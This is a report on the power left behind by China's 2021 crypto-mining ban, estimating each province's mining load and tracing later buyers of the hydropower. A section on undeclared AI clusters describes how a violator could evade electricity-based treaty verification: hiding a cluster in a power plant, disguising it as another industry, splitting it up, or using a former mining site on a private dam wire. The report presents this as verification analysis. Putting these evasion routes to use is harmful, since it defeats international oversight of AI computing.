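# Power left behind by China's 2021 crypto-mining ban and its reuse for AI computing

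## Crypto mining in China, the 2021 ban and undeclared AI clusters

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a bank. A worldwide network of computers keeps the record of payments, and the owners of those computers, called miners, earn new bitcoins for the work. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) put China's share of world mining at 75.5% in September 2019 and still 46% in April 2021. Over the next few months, Chinese authorities closed almost the whole industry, which removed several gigawatts of electricity demand. Some of the regions that lost their miners now host large AI data centres. What happened to the miners' power supply is therefore relevant to estimating how much AI computing China can run, or could run without declaring it.

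### How mining uses power

A mining machine takes a batch of recent payments, adds an arbitrary number and runs both through a fixed mathematical function. If the result misses a target set by the network's rules, the machine changes the number and tries again, trillions of times a second. The first miner to hit the target adds the batch to the public record and collects the reward. Every guess has the same chance, so a miner's expected income depends on its share of all guesses. The number of guesses per second is called the hash rate, and researchers use it to infer how much mining happens and where. Extra machines increase the supply of new bitcoins only briefly, because the network readjusts the difficulty about every two weeks, but they also increase the electricity bill. The expense is deliberate because, as Anton Dek of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance explains in Dialogue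 Earth's *‘Great mining migration’*, it keeps an attacker from taking over the network.

Miners earn the same for a given amount of computation wherever they are, so they compete largely on what they pay for power. Electricity made up more than 80% of cash operating costs for the 49 firms surveyed for Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). In China, miners looking for cheap power went to regions that produced more than they could easily use or transmit elsewhere. Xinjiang offered inexpensive coal power, low temperatures that kept the machines cool, and underdeveloped grids that sometimes left the region with excess supply (Fortune, 2021). Sichuan and Yunnan, in the mountainous south-west, had hydropower, which was plentiful in the wet season, from roughly May to October.

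Many miners spent the dry season in Xinjiang and moved their machines to Sichuan when the rains came. Rauchs tracked this move using data from four mining pools (groups of miners who combine their guesses and split the rewards) that covered about 37% of the network. During the wet season of 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. This complicates any later count of abandoned sites, because a mining farm (a building or group of buildings full of these machines) in Xinjiang and another in Sichuan may have housed the same machines in different seasons. Adding up the peak load of each region could therefore count those machines twice.

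Some miners in the south-west bought power directly from small hydropower stations over private wires. The Block's *Here's what Yunnan is actually doing with bitcoin mining* describes this arrangement as common but legally grey, because it cut the State Grid and the local government out of the proceeds. Other miners went through official channels. The Sichuan government had set up special industrial zones to attract heavy users of electricity who would absorb surplus summer hydropower, and from 2020 it approved dozens of mining farms there. These farms registered with the government and paid a premium for a stable supply from the state-owned grid, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*.

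### The ban, from February to September 2021

In April 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, proposed listing crypto mining among the industries to be eliminated, but dropped it from the final list. The 2021 ban was a series of separate orders that different authorities issued for different reasons.

Inner Mongolia acted first, and on 25 February its development and reform commission released a draft plan to close all cryptocurrency mining by the end of April, according to Caixin's *Bitcoin Mining’s Days Are Numbered in One China Province* (2021). It did so because the region had to cut its energy consumption per unit of economic output by 3% that year, and miners used coal power while adding little output. Three regional agencies issued the final notice on 9 March. China Daily's *Inner Mongolia to shut down cryptocurrency mining projects in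 April* (2021) reported that the agencies also undertook in the notice to control the scale of data-centre construction, so the region's officials were unlikely to be saving the miners' electricity for other computers at that point.

The central government gave a different reason for acting against mining on 21 May, when Vice-Premier Liu He chaired a meeting of the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee. The Chinese government's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021) puts the call to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin" in a passage about financial risk, with no mention of energy. The meeting did not itself close any mines, but it gave local officials a political instruction, which those in Xinjiang, Qinghai and Sichuan soon cited.

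Energy remained a concern for local authorities. On 25 May, Inner Mongolia's commission proposed heavy penalties for anyone still mining. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) connects the proposal with the region's mandatory energy targets. Fortune reported a further motive, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of an official inquiry, who said that a Xinjiang coal mine where an accident trapped 21 people in April had reopened without permission to help meet demand from crypto farms.

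On 9 June the development and reform commission of Changji, a prefecture in Xinjiang, told officials in the Zhundong industrial park to shut down all crypto mining there by two o'clock that afternoon. Zhundong covers 15,500 square kilometres of coal-fired power plants and factories, and The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021) counts its mining farms among the largest in the country. The commission cited the May meeting and national rules for reviewing the energy use of new investment projects. The order applied only to this park. On the same day, the government of neighbouring Qinghai closed every crypto mine in the province. Sixth Tone's *China’s Crypto Crackdown Spreads to Qinghai and Xinjiang* adds that Beijing had reprimanded both regions in May for missing their energy targets.

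Yunnan's measures were narrower. Several outlets announced a ban there based on a screenshot, then withdrew the story because the document looked forged. On 12 June the provincial energy bureau confirmed that it wanted local departments to inspect mining farms by the end of the month and to close or correct those that took hydropower from stations without authorisation. The offence was bypassing the grid, and mining itself remained legal in the province for the time being. By the end of September, according to Forkast's *China’s Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining*, the bureau had identified 246 small and midsize hydropower stations and told them to stop supplying miners.

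On 18 June, Sichuan's development and reform commission and energy bureau named 26 suspected mining companies and ordered their closure by 20 June. They also told power companies to check their remaining customers, cut off any miners they found and report by 25 June, and they forbade local governments to approve new projects. In the translation that CoinDesk published, the notice cites only the May committee meeting and a meeting of the provincial government as grounds. Carbon emissions would have been an awkward argument against farms that ran on hydropower. Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) places the 26 projects in Aba, Ganzi, Ya'an, Panzhihua and Liangshan, and dates most of them to between 2018 and 2021. Most were also in the official hydropower zones, so the companies that had registered with the government were the first to lose their supply.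 Sichuan's miners had reportedly expected to stay until the wet season ended in September, but their machines were shut down in the early hours of 20 June.

Barrett (2021), in *China is rationing hydropower—and Bitcoin mines are getting cut off*, argues that China closed mines that ran on surplus clean power because the surplus was disappearing. Many in the industry instead took the closures as proof that Beijing simply disliked a currency outside its control. Drought had reduced Yunnan's hydropower output in April to 11% below its level two years earlier, while electricity demand in the province had risen 30% in a year. The number of aluminium smelters there had grown from three in 2019 to eight, and they used 18% of the province's power. The evidence is good for Yunnan but weaker for Sichuan, where it rests mostly on one consultant's judgement and on a long-distance line to Shanghai with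 spare capacity. The Sichuan notice does not mention a shortage. One dry spring is not enough to settle why the mines were closed, but if Barrett is right, some of the power that miners gave up in June 2021 already had other buyers waiting.

The national rule came last, on 24 September, when the National Development and Reform Commission published a notice issued jointly with ten other authorities and dated 3 September. It prohibited new mining projects everywhere and required existing ones to wind down. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) summarised the grounds as heavy energy use, high carbon emissions and little contribution to the economy. Power generators could no longer sell to miners. Mines that were still winding down had to pay a surcharge of at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour, in provinces where commercial power cost perhaps 0.6 to 0.8 yuan.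 The central bank and other bodies issued a separate notice that month on trading in virtual currencies, which is easily confused with the mining notice but does not concern power.

In the mining notice, the commission told officials to distinguish mining from big data and cloud computing, industries that it wanted to grow, and forbade miners to pass themselves off as data centres. The ban therefore applied to mining and not to the sites or their electricity, so a data centre could lawfully take over a former mining site.

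By then, most of the machines had long been off. An industry expert cited by Dialogue Earth estimated that 90% of China's mining centres had stopped by the end of June, although Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) later found a good deal of covert mining there.

### What the miners left behind

None of these orders closed a power station. Whether they left spare electricity behind depends on two ideas that people often merge. Stranded power is generating capacity that cannot sell its output at a worthwhile price, because local demand or transmission is lacking. Curtailment is output that a plant could have produced but that nobody took, such as water spilled past the turbines. (Miners also use the word for switching off their own machines when power is scarce, which is nearly the opposite.)

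Suppose a 100-megawatt hydropower station stands in a valley that uses 10 megawatts, and the line out of the valley can carry 50. In the wet season, 40 megawatts are stranded, which over 150 days of high water comes to 144 gigawatt-hours of curtailment. In the dry season, the river can generate only 30 megawatts, all of which is sold, so nothing is stranded. A 40-megawatt mining farm next to the dam would use exactly the wet-season surplus. If the government closes the farm, the water spills again, unless a smelter has opened nearby or the grid company has strengthened the line in the meantime. In that case, the farm is empty but there is no spare power.

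The phrase "left behind" can refer to a power station, a grid connection, a building or a supply contract, and the ban affected each differently. The stations kept generating for whoever would buy. The grid connections, meaning the lines and transformers that bring bulk power to a site, also survived the orders, but not every farm had one. A farm in a Sichuan industrial zone drew on the state-owned grid, while many farms on private wires depended entirely on a neighbouring dam and were exposed to its seasonal changes and breakdowns. The buildings lost their tenants. The orders destroyed the supply contracts, since generators could no longer supply miners on any terms.

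A company that wanted to run AI chips at such a site would need a new contract, at whatever price the smelters and coastal cities had since set. It would also have trouble using a private wire, because the Yunnan authorities objected to the arrangement itself and would object to a data centre using one too. A state body that wanted to keep a site secret might see the private wire as an advantage.

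### Undeclared clusters

A training cluster is a group of AI chips networked closely enough to train one model together. It is undeclared if a state or company has not reported it when an agreement would require them to or, without such an agreement, has not made it public.

Only the second half of the definition applies to China, because as of December 2026 no agreement obliges it to declare its AI clusters to another country or an international body. The closest is an understanding that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but not for an inventory of computing sites or for inspections. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that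 humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A national plan from late 2021, which Mizuho Bank summarised for its clients, requires China's local governments to report annually to the National Development and Reform Commission on the size, utilisation and energy use of each data centre with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts. Any serious training cluster would be far above that threshold of about 250 kilowatts. If local governments comply, the commission should know of clusters that nobody abroad has heard of. An "undeclared" cluster in China is therefore one that outsiders don't know about, and it need not break any rule.

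*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers a hypothetical treaty that limits the size of data centres or training runs, and assumes that some party will try to hide a violation. Electricity is one of the few things a large cluster cannot do without, so an inspector would look for unexplained demand. The paper notes that a violator could evade this check by putting the data centre inside a power plant, disguising it as another heavy user of energy, or splitting the computing among several smaller sites.

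A former crypto-mining farm beside a dam could suit an undeclared AI cluster. It already has power lines and a building, often in a remote valley, and if it draws power directly from the dam, its consumption may never appear in the grid company's records. The concern is that such a site would need less new construction, so outside observers would have less to notice. It would still need chips to train AI models, and none of this is evidence that anyone has used a former mine this way.

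When Inner Mongolia's commission went after the remaining crypto miners in May 2021, the places it put under supervision included data centres, cloud-computing companies, factories' private power plants and internet cafés, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021).

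## Estimating how much power mining used in each province

Miners kept quiet about where they worked and how much electricity they bought, so estimates of their power use start from the hash rate, which anyone can work out from Bitcoin's public record. The rest is multiplication:

power used in a province = power of the whole Bitcoin network × China's share of the hash rate × the province's share of China's hash rate

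### From the whole network to a province

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimates how much power the whole Bitcoin network uses in its Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index. Nobody can see which machines are running, so the centre assumes that miners use only profitable ones. According to the index's *Methodology*, the centre lists more than 100 models, discards any that would lose money with electricity at 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and averages the energy the rest need for a trillion guesses. It then multiplies this average by the hash rate and adds 10% for cooling and other overheads.

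Cambridge estimated that Bitcoin mining worldwide used about 121 terawatt-hours a year in the first half of 2021 (quoted in Mellor, 2021, *Is China's Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining's emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?*). That is an average of 13.8 gigawatts (GW) over the 8,760 hours in a year. China's 46% share in April 2021 comes to 6.4 GW.

The centre has since concluded that it overestimated 2021. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, explains that the index used to give equal weight to every profitable model less than five years old. When the price of bitcoin soared, old and inefficient machines became profitable on paper, so the index counted large numbers of them as running. In sales records from Canaan, one of the three big manufacturers, models released in 2021 made up 44.8% of all the hash rate sold since 2017, but the old index gave models that new only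 12.1% of the network. The revised index gives newer models more weight, which raises their share to 20.9%, still less than half of Canaan's figure. The revision cut the estimate for 2021 by 14%, from 104.0 to 89.0 terawatt-hours. The same cut would bring China's 6.4 GW down to 5.4 GW. This is only a rough correction, because the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Change Log* records two other changes to the method between the spring of 2021 and the 2023 revision.

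The revision also gives a conversion rate for checking the estimate. Researchers measure the network's hash rate in exahashes per second (EH/s), or billions of billions of guesses a second. Including overheads, one EH/s took about 70 megawatts (MW) in 2021 by the revised index and 82 MW by the old one. The most efficient machines set a much lower floor. One of them, the Antminer S19 Pro, draws 3.25 kilowatts for 110 trillion guesses a second, according to S&P Global's *Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index rebounds from monthly low*. If every miner had used this model, China's share of the hash rate in the spring of 2021 would have needed only about 2.5 GW.

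Other published totals are rougher. An appendix to *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data-centre industry, puts Chinese mining at about 5 GW at its peak. Mellor also quotes an estimate by the consultancy Rystad Energy that Chinese miners used 86 terawatt-hours in 2020, an average of 9.8 GW. That seems too high, because *Economic estimation of Bitcoin mining’s climate damages* puts global Bitcoin mining that year at 75.4 terawatt-hours.

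The centre publishes a map of mining by province. *Bitcoin blackout* (Scharnowski and Shi, 2026) uses it to estimate that Xinjiang had about 25% of the world's mining in the spring of 2021. That is 54% of China's share, or 3.5 GW. For the other three provinces, the map's shares for April 2020, the same time of year, give a rough guide, which its provincial data up to June 2021 could refine. BeInCrypto copied the April 2020 shares from the map as 35.76% for Xinjiang, 9.66% for Sichuan, 8.07% for Inner Mongolia and 5.42% for Yunnan. These are shares of the world total, of which China had 65.08%, though Asia Times described some of them as shares of the national total. Reading them as national shares would underestimate every province by about a third.

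Dividing each province's 2020 share of world mining by China's 65.08% gives Xinjiang 55% of Chinese mining, Sichuan 15%, Inner Mongolia 12% and Yunnan 8%. Other provinces had the remaining 10% or so. Xinjiang's share was almost the same a year later, so the other shares had probably changed little too, except in Inner Mongolia, where the authorities began closing farms in January 2021. Applying the 2020 shares to China's 6.4 GW gives 0.9 GW for Sichuan, 0.8 GW for Inner Mongolia and 0.5 GW for Yunnan in April 2021.

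### The seasonal trap

April is the end of the dry season, when Sichuan's mining was near its lowest and Xinjiang's near its highest. Because the two provinces peaked at different times of year, adding their highest monthly shares overstates their combined power use. In the 2020 figures from Rauchs, those shares were 55.1% for Xinjiang and 61.1% for Sichuan, or 116% of Chinese mining. With a national total of 6.4 GW, the two provinces would have used 7.4 GW, more than the whole country.

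Estimates for different provinces can be added together if they are for the same month. Xinjiang and Sichuan together had 70.0% of Chinese mining at the start of the season (55.1% plus 14.9%) and 70.7% at the peak (9.6% plus 61.1%). With the same national total, both shares equal about 4.5 GW.

The 4.5 GW total is the right one for counting machines or the electricity used at one time. The 7.4 GW total is closer to the capacity of the grid connections, because a farm in Xinjiang kept its lines and transformers after its machines moved to Sichuan. A new tenant could in principle use both sites at once, which the miners never did, but the Sichuan site would have cheap hydropower for only about half the year.

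The move took weeks because miners had to unplug the machines, truck them across several provinces and switch them on again, according to The Block's *Why China’s bitcoin mining dominance is fading*. In spring and autumn, some machines were therefore on the road and missing from the hash rate.

Averages over longer periods are safer to use than peaks because each province's share of mining changed with the seasons. George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, calculate from the Cambridge data that Sichuan and Yunnan together had 63% of Chinese mining in the wet months and 30% in the dry ones. Alex de Vries, who runs a website that tracks Bitcoin's electricity use, put the wet-season figure at 80% in an interview for *China's pledge to crack down on mining* (Tully, 2021). Over the twelve months to July 2021, the two provinces together averaged 42% and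 Xinjiang averaged 36%, according to *Ethereum Emissions* (2021). Applying these averages to the 6.4 GW total gives about 2.7 GW for Sichuan and Yunnan and 2.3 GW for Xinjiang.

Sichuan closed its mining farms in June 2021, before they reached that year's peak. Their load was probably highest in the wet season of 2020, when the world network averaged 8.6 GW. If China still had 65% of that load, Sichuan's 61.1% share of the Chinese total came to 3.4 GW.

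### Checking the estimate from below

The estimate is easiest to check in Inner Mongolia. Authorities there closed 35 mining companies between January and April 2021, which could save 5.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Xinhua figures in the South China Morning Post's *Sichuan takes lenient stance on bitcoin mining amid national crackdown*. If the farms ran all year, they drew about 590 MW, or 17 MW per company. That is three-quarters of the 0.8 GW that the map implies, and some farms were still open, as Baotou, the region's largest city, was asking residents to report mines disguised as data centres. Some miners came north only for the dry season. If all 35 companies had run for only half the year, their load would have been about 1.2 GW, which the map does not support.

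A 17 MW company would have been small beside the farm that Caixin's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) describes in Heishui county, Sichuan. The farm filled two floors of a warehouse with 80,000 machines, cooled by 2,000 giant fans, and its owner had negotiated the power from a state-owned hydropower plant. How much power it used depends heavily on the model of machine, which Caixin does not name. An Antminer S9, a common machine from 2016, draws roughly 1.2 kilowatts, so 80,000 of them would need about 105 MW with overheads. The same number of S19 Pros would need about 285 MW, but they would also have made about 5% of the world's guesses. That is a large share for one warehouse, so the true load was probably closer to 105 MW.

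The farm's owner, whom Caixin calls Liu Weimin, had more than ten farms in Sichuan. Industry insiders thought these farms used one-eighth of the province's mining electricity. Liu said that in peak season they produced 70 to 80 of the roughly 900 bitcoins issued worldwide each day, or 8% to 9%. If both figures were right, Sichuan would have had between 62% and 71% of the world's mining. The map's estimate is about 40%, even at the peak of 2020. Liu may have exaggerated or counted coins from farms elsewhere, or the insiders may have guessed too low. A provincial total based on accounts of individual farms could be wrong by half or more.

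Accidents and closures give better evidence, because their effects show up in the hash rate of the whole network. After a Xinjiang coal mine flooded in April 2021, the local government ordered safety inspections that shut several power stations, and miners lost power for about a week from 16 April. CoinDesk's *How Accidents in Chinese Coal Mines Are Affecting Bitcoin Mining* (2021) put the lost hash rate at up to 35 EH/s, which converts to between 2.4 and 2.9 GW. The Block's *Bitcoin's hash rate set to regain loss* (2021) found a fall of 16% over three days and about 20% over seven. Scharnowski and Shi, using complete data years later, found a fall of 24%, or 3.3 GW on the old index. A figure of one-third appears alongside de Vries's remarks to Tully, but it looks too high. Part of the disagreement is due to chance, because analysts infer the hash rate from how quickly miners find the winning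 numbers, which depends partly on luck over a few days.

A loss of 24% is nearly all of the 25% that Xinjiang supposedly had, although miners at the time thought about a fifth of the province's machines were still running. The mismatch may arise because the map shows monthly averages, and most of Xinjiang's mining was offline for seven days of April. If the centre averaged over the whole month, Xinjiang's normal share was about 29% of the world, or 4.0 GW, and a loss of 24% means roughly four-fifths of the province's mining went offline.

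Mustafa Yilham of the mining firm Bixin used the same blackout to argue that China had become much less important to mining. Yilham assumed that 80% of Chinese mining was in Xinjiang and that the blackout had stopped 80% of that. Since the whole network had lost 20% to 25% of its mining, China's share could have been at most 32% to 40%. The first assumption is the weak one. Using the map's 54% instead of 80%, the same calculation puts China's share between 46% and 58%.

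The closures in June fit the higher figures. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) reports that the network's hash rate fell from 180 EH/s in mid-May to just under 90 at the end of June, and infers that China had held 50% to 60% of it. A fall of 90 EH/s corresponds to between 6.3 and 7.4 GW. Some of the fall may have come from miners outside China switching off because the price of bitcoin had dropped by over 40% since April.

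Miners in Xinjiang with a combined load of 1.9 GW reportedly shut down after the order of 9 June, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021). That is about half the April estimate, but a lower figure would be expected because some of the machines had already left for the south.

Sichuan's mining load has to be estimated from the network's hash rate, which averaged 127 EH/s in the week before the order of 18 June and 111 EH/s a day after it. That drop of 16 EH/s corresponds to between 1.1 and 1.3 GW. By the end of the month the network had lost another 21 EH/s or more, for a total of between 2.6 and 3.0 GW, though some of that load was in Yunnan and other provinces. Sichuan's miners were therefore probably using between 1 and 3 GW when the power was cut, less than at the 2020 peak, with the wet season only a few weeks old.

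George and colleagues estimated the power used by mining without relying on the hash rate. They compared monthly electricity use in the four main mining provinces with use in the rest of China, before and after May 2021, allowing for weather, seasons and existing trends. Consumption in the four provinces fell by 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month relative to the others, or 6.4 GW. This is very close to the figure from the index, but the agreement is partly luck, because the estimated fall rose to 6,768 gigawatt-hours a month, or 9.3 GW, when they put Chinese provinces and American states into one calculation.

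The study is good evidence that several gigawatts of demand disappeared, but its results for individual provinces are weak. It found no fall in Sichuan. If Xinjiang, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia accounted for the whole 6.4 GW, they lost an average of 2.1 GW each, which is too little for Xinjiang and several times too much for the other two. Yunnan was also short of hydropower that year, and a shortage lowers consumption regardless of mining.

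### Where the map can mislead

The centre estimates where miners are from the internet addresses they use to connect to mining pools. Until January 2021 all the data came from three pools headquartered in China, BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC, so it probably overstated the country's share. In February the centre added Foundry, a mainly American pool, which may explain some of the apparent drop in China's share from 65% in April 2020 to 46% a year later. The fall in the network's computing power in June suggests that 46% was somewhat too low. If China's share was 55%, the middle of The Block's range, its miners would have used 7.6 GW by the old index and 6.5 GW by the revised one.

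The estimates of each province's share are less reliable than the estimate of the national share. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* for the map, mining pools could choose whether to report provincial data, and the centre used data from the pools that did to fill in for those that did not. The sample never covered more than 38% of the network.

Some miners also hid their IP addresses behind virtual private networks or proxy servers. One pool's data placed a suspicious amount of mining in Zhejiang, a coastal province, so the centre redistributed it among the other provinces in proportion to their existing shares. Germany and Ireland also show large shares, but the centre knows of no significant mining in either. If some of those machines were really in China, the 46% is too low for this reason too. Most miners had little reason to hide their location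 before the ban, because routing through a distant server slows the connection and reduces their income. The ban gave them a much stronger reason, which makes the later data much harder to use.

An off-grid farm on a private wire from a small dam still connects to a pool, so its machines count towards the hash rate, but its electricity may never enter the provincial statistics. George and colleagues suggest this as one reason they saw no fall in Sichuan, along with mild enforcement at first. The hash-rate map is therefore the better guide to Sichuan and Yunnan, where such farms were common.

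Two further problems probably make the estimates too low. The multiplication only works if Chinese machines were as efficient as those elsewhere, but very cheap summer hydropower keeps older, less efficient machines profitable for longer, so China's share of the electricity may have exceeded its share of the guesses. The index also covers only Bitcoin. *Compute at Scale* attributes about a third of the energy used in crypto mining worldwide to other currencies, chiefly Ethereum, which people mined on graphics cards. If the proportion was the same in China, these currencies would add about 3 GW, but nobody has mapped their miners by province. *Ethereum Emissions* assumes that they were distributed like the Bitcoin miners.

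### Ranges for the four provinces

The ranges below cover Bitcoin only. In general, the low end uses the revised index and a 46% Chinese share (5.4 GW in total), and the high end uses the old index and a 55% share (7.6 GW). For Inner Mongolia, the low end is the load of the 35 closed companies.

Yunnan's wet-season figure is the least certain. At the 2020 peak, Sichuan and Xinjiang accounted for 71% of Chinese mining. If the remaining provinces kept their April shares, Yunnan had only about 7%. The high estimate of 1.2 GW comes from George and colleagues, who found that Yunnan's fossil-fuel power stations generated 903 gigawatt-hours less per month after the ban.

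The wet-season column shows what the 2021 peak would have been without the ban. Adding Xinjiang's April figure to Sichuan's wet-season figure gives a rough total for grid connections, but counts many machines twice.

| Province | April 2021 (GW) | Wet-season peak without the ban (GW) | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 3.0–4.1 | 0.5–0.7 | About 3.3 GW lost in the April blackout; 1.9 GW reportedly shut down in June |
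| Sichuan | 0.8–1.1 | 3.3–4.6 | About 3.4 GW at the 2020 peak; 1–3 GW cut off in June 2021 |
| Yunnan | 0.5–0.6 | 0.4–1.2 | Fall in fossil-fuel generation, which the drought may have distorted |
| Inner Mongolia | 0.6–0.9 (before the closures began in January) | None; the region had ordered all farms to close by the end of April | 0.59 GW at 35 closed companies |

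## Finding out where the power went after the ban

Most of the power that miners gave up in 2021 did not stay idle for long. Factories and coastal cities soon competed for hydropower from Sichuan and Yunnan. In Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, power stations could burn less coal until other customers wanted the output. Some small dams in remote valleys probably still spill water that would once have powered mining machines, but the lost power is small compared with the wind and solar power that China now wastes.

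### Surplus hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan

Most small hydropower stations in the south-west are run-of-river plants, which have little or no storage. When the river is high, they must generate at once or let the water bypass the turbines, whereas a large dam can store summer rain for use in winter. Jiang Zhuoer, founder of the mining firm BTC.TOP, says in the South China Morning Post that output triples in the wet season, while electricity use for air conditioning rises by only 30%.

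Jiang had an interest in making mining look useful, but official figures support the general point. In the first nine months of 2017, Yunnan's hydropower stations delivered 165.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) to the grid and spilled water that could have generated another 24.1 TWh, according to Guizhou Energy Bureau's *前三季度重点地区及主要河流（河段）水电利用统计表*, a table of hydropower use by province and river. The table gives only 12.4 TWh for Sichuan, but that figure covers only water released when plants cut output at times of low demand. Sichuan used 88% of its available hydropower, which implies a total loss of about 32 TWh.

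The losses varied by river. Plants on the lower Jinsha, where giant dams feed long-distance lines, used 94.5% of what was available, while plants on the Dadu used 66.3%. The Dadu runs through Aba, Ganzi and Ya'an, where many of Sichuan's mining farms stood, and the lines out of those valleys couldn't carry all of the summer's output. Ganzi alone wasted 16.3 TWh in 2017, according to CoinDesk's *Chinese City Known for Bitcoin Mining Seeks Blockchain Firms* (2020). If all of that was wasted in the six wet months, it averaged 3.7 GW, slightly more than all of Sichuan's miners used at their peak in 2020.

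In 2019, Sichuan set up special industrial zones in six remote areas to absorb this surplus, partly to get miners off private wires. The Block's *Chinese hydropower hub reveals 'blockchain computing' plan* explains that the province had been cracking down on direct supply from dams but did not want to lose the miners' summer demand. In April 2020, Ya'an advised blockchain companies to build near power stations that had both a surplus and a connection to the State Grid. Liangshan attracted five "big data" projects that turned out to be mining farms. According to Feng and Borak's *Bitcoin dreams dry up in China*, nine of the 26 mines that Sichuan ordered to close in June 2021 were former model enterprises.

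Even in the zones, the surplus depended on the weather. On 16 May 2021, the State Grid in Aba told energy-intensive companies to cut consumption because hot weather had raised demand before the rains arrived. The Block's *Bitcoin hash rate drops as Sichuan miners face short-term power cap* (2021) adds that national limits on coal were making it harder for Sichuan to buy power from the north.

The surplus was also shrinking. Hydropower stations across China spilled water that could have generated 30.1 TWh in 2020, according to Yicai Global, compared with at least 36 TWh in Sichuan and Yunnan alone in those nine months of 2017. Miners probably account for part of the fall. Those in the two provinces drew an average of 2.7 GW, or about 24 TWh a year, so closing them could have nearly doubled the national waste if nobody else had taken the power.

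### Small dams for sale

Two weeks after Sichuan closed its mines, Yicai Global found owners of small hydropower stations advertising them on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. The stations had capacities below 50 megawatts (MW), and most were in Sichuan, Yunnan and neighbouring Guangxi. Yicai Global attributes the listings to poor returns and environmental regulation and explicitly rules out the ban as the cause, so they are not clear evidence of stranded power.

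One seller, Zhang Huifu, had paid 80 million yuan in 2011 for a 9 MW station in Sichuan and had never recovered the money. The grid paid 0.26 yuan per kilowatt-hour and miners paid 0.32, or 23% more. Zhang made a little over 1 million yuan a year. If that was profit, the miners' higher price would have added about as much in 77 days at full output. The ban may have made a poor investment worse, but the grid would still buy the station's power at the lower price whenever the line had spare capacity, so the power was not necessarily stranded.

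Another owner, Li Chengming, was selling a 200-kilowatt station in Guangxi that brought in a steady income. Li found the work lonely and had trouble hiring anyone to live there. Neither owner had run out of customers, though two owners are weak evidence about a whole industry.

Regulators were closing many of these stations at the same time. Sichuan's water department had listed 5,131 small stations for an environmental review, and by 30 June 2021, ten days after the mines closed, it had suspended 1,360 of them, according to Forkast. Another 3,528 had made the required changes. The campaign began before the mines closed. Yicai Global reports that regulators had told a fifth of Sichuan's small stations, or about 1,000, to shut in 2020. The province had announced in January 2019 that it would allow no new small stations, according to JEPIC's *中国：四川省、今後、小規模水力発電所の開発を全面的に禁止する方針* (2019), a notice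 from a Japanese body that studies the power industry abroad.

A suspended station has no electricity to sell, so its capacity is lost rather than stranded. The review may have removed some of the dams that supplied miners, although the published totals do not include the stations' capacity or customers.

### New buyers for the hydropower

Later in 2021, blackouts and factory shutdowns hit roughly 20 provinces, according to Changemakr's *China’s coal power rebounds as record clean energy goes to waste* (2026). High coal prices were the main cause. Hydropower that could reach the same grids became more valuable as a result.

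Aluminium companies had moved to Yunnan for cheap hydropower, but the province was also short of power and ordered smelters to cut production in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Smelters need power all year, whereas many miners used to leave for Xinjiang in the dry season. The smelters could take over the miners' summer supply, but they made the winter shortage worse.

In August 2022, a drought and heatwave cut Sichuan's hydropower output by about half. To keep homes supplied, the province closed factories for days, including some that made batteries and silicon for solar panels. Both industries had also come to Sichuan for its hydropower. August is normally the middle of the wet season, when miners would have been running at full load, so a company that had taken over their supply would have lost it when it expected the largest surplus.

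New lines also gave the big dams more customers. Between June 2021 and the end of 2022, three direct-current lines opened from Liangshan to Jiangxi, Jiangsu and Zhejiang provinces, each able to carry 8 GW. Together they could carry seven times the peak load of Sichuan's miners. But two of them serve the new Baihetan dam, whose 16 GW would fill both, so older stations gained much less than 24 GW of new transmission capacity.

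By 2025, Sichuan and Yunnan were each sending a net total of more than 100 TWh a year to other provinces, according to Ding, Sun and Yang's *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (2026). That averages at least 11 GW per province, compared with 2.7 GW for miners in the two provinces combined. Sichuan sends about a third of its electricity elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *China's Sichuan breaks 100 mln-kw mark in hydropower installed capacity* (2025).

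These exports do not help every station. A station at the end of a weak local line cannot use a high-voltage link 100 kilometres away, and strengthening its connection may cost more than the extra summer sales would bring in. Stations that sold to miners over private wires are the most likely to have this problem. Recent provincial figures for spilled water are scarce, so nobody can tell from public data how many of these stations found another buyer.

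Rainfall could still bring back a larger surplus. Hydropower output across China rose by 49 TWh in the first half of 2026, according to *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026), a study of China's coal power by two energy research groups. But output could also fall again quickly. In June, Myllyvirta (2026) warned in *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026* that a strong El Niño, forecast for later in the year, could limit hydropower.

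### Spare coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia

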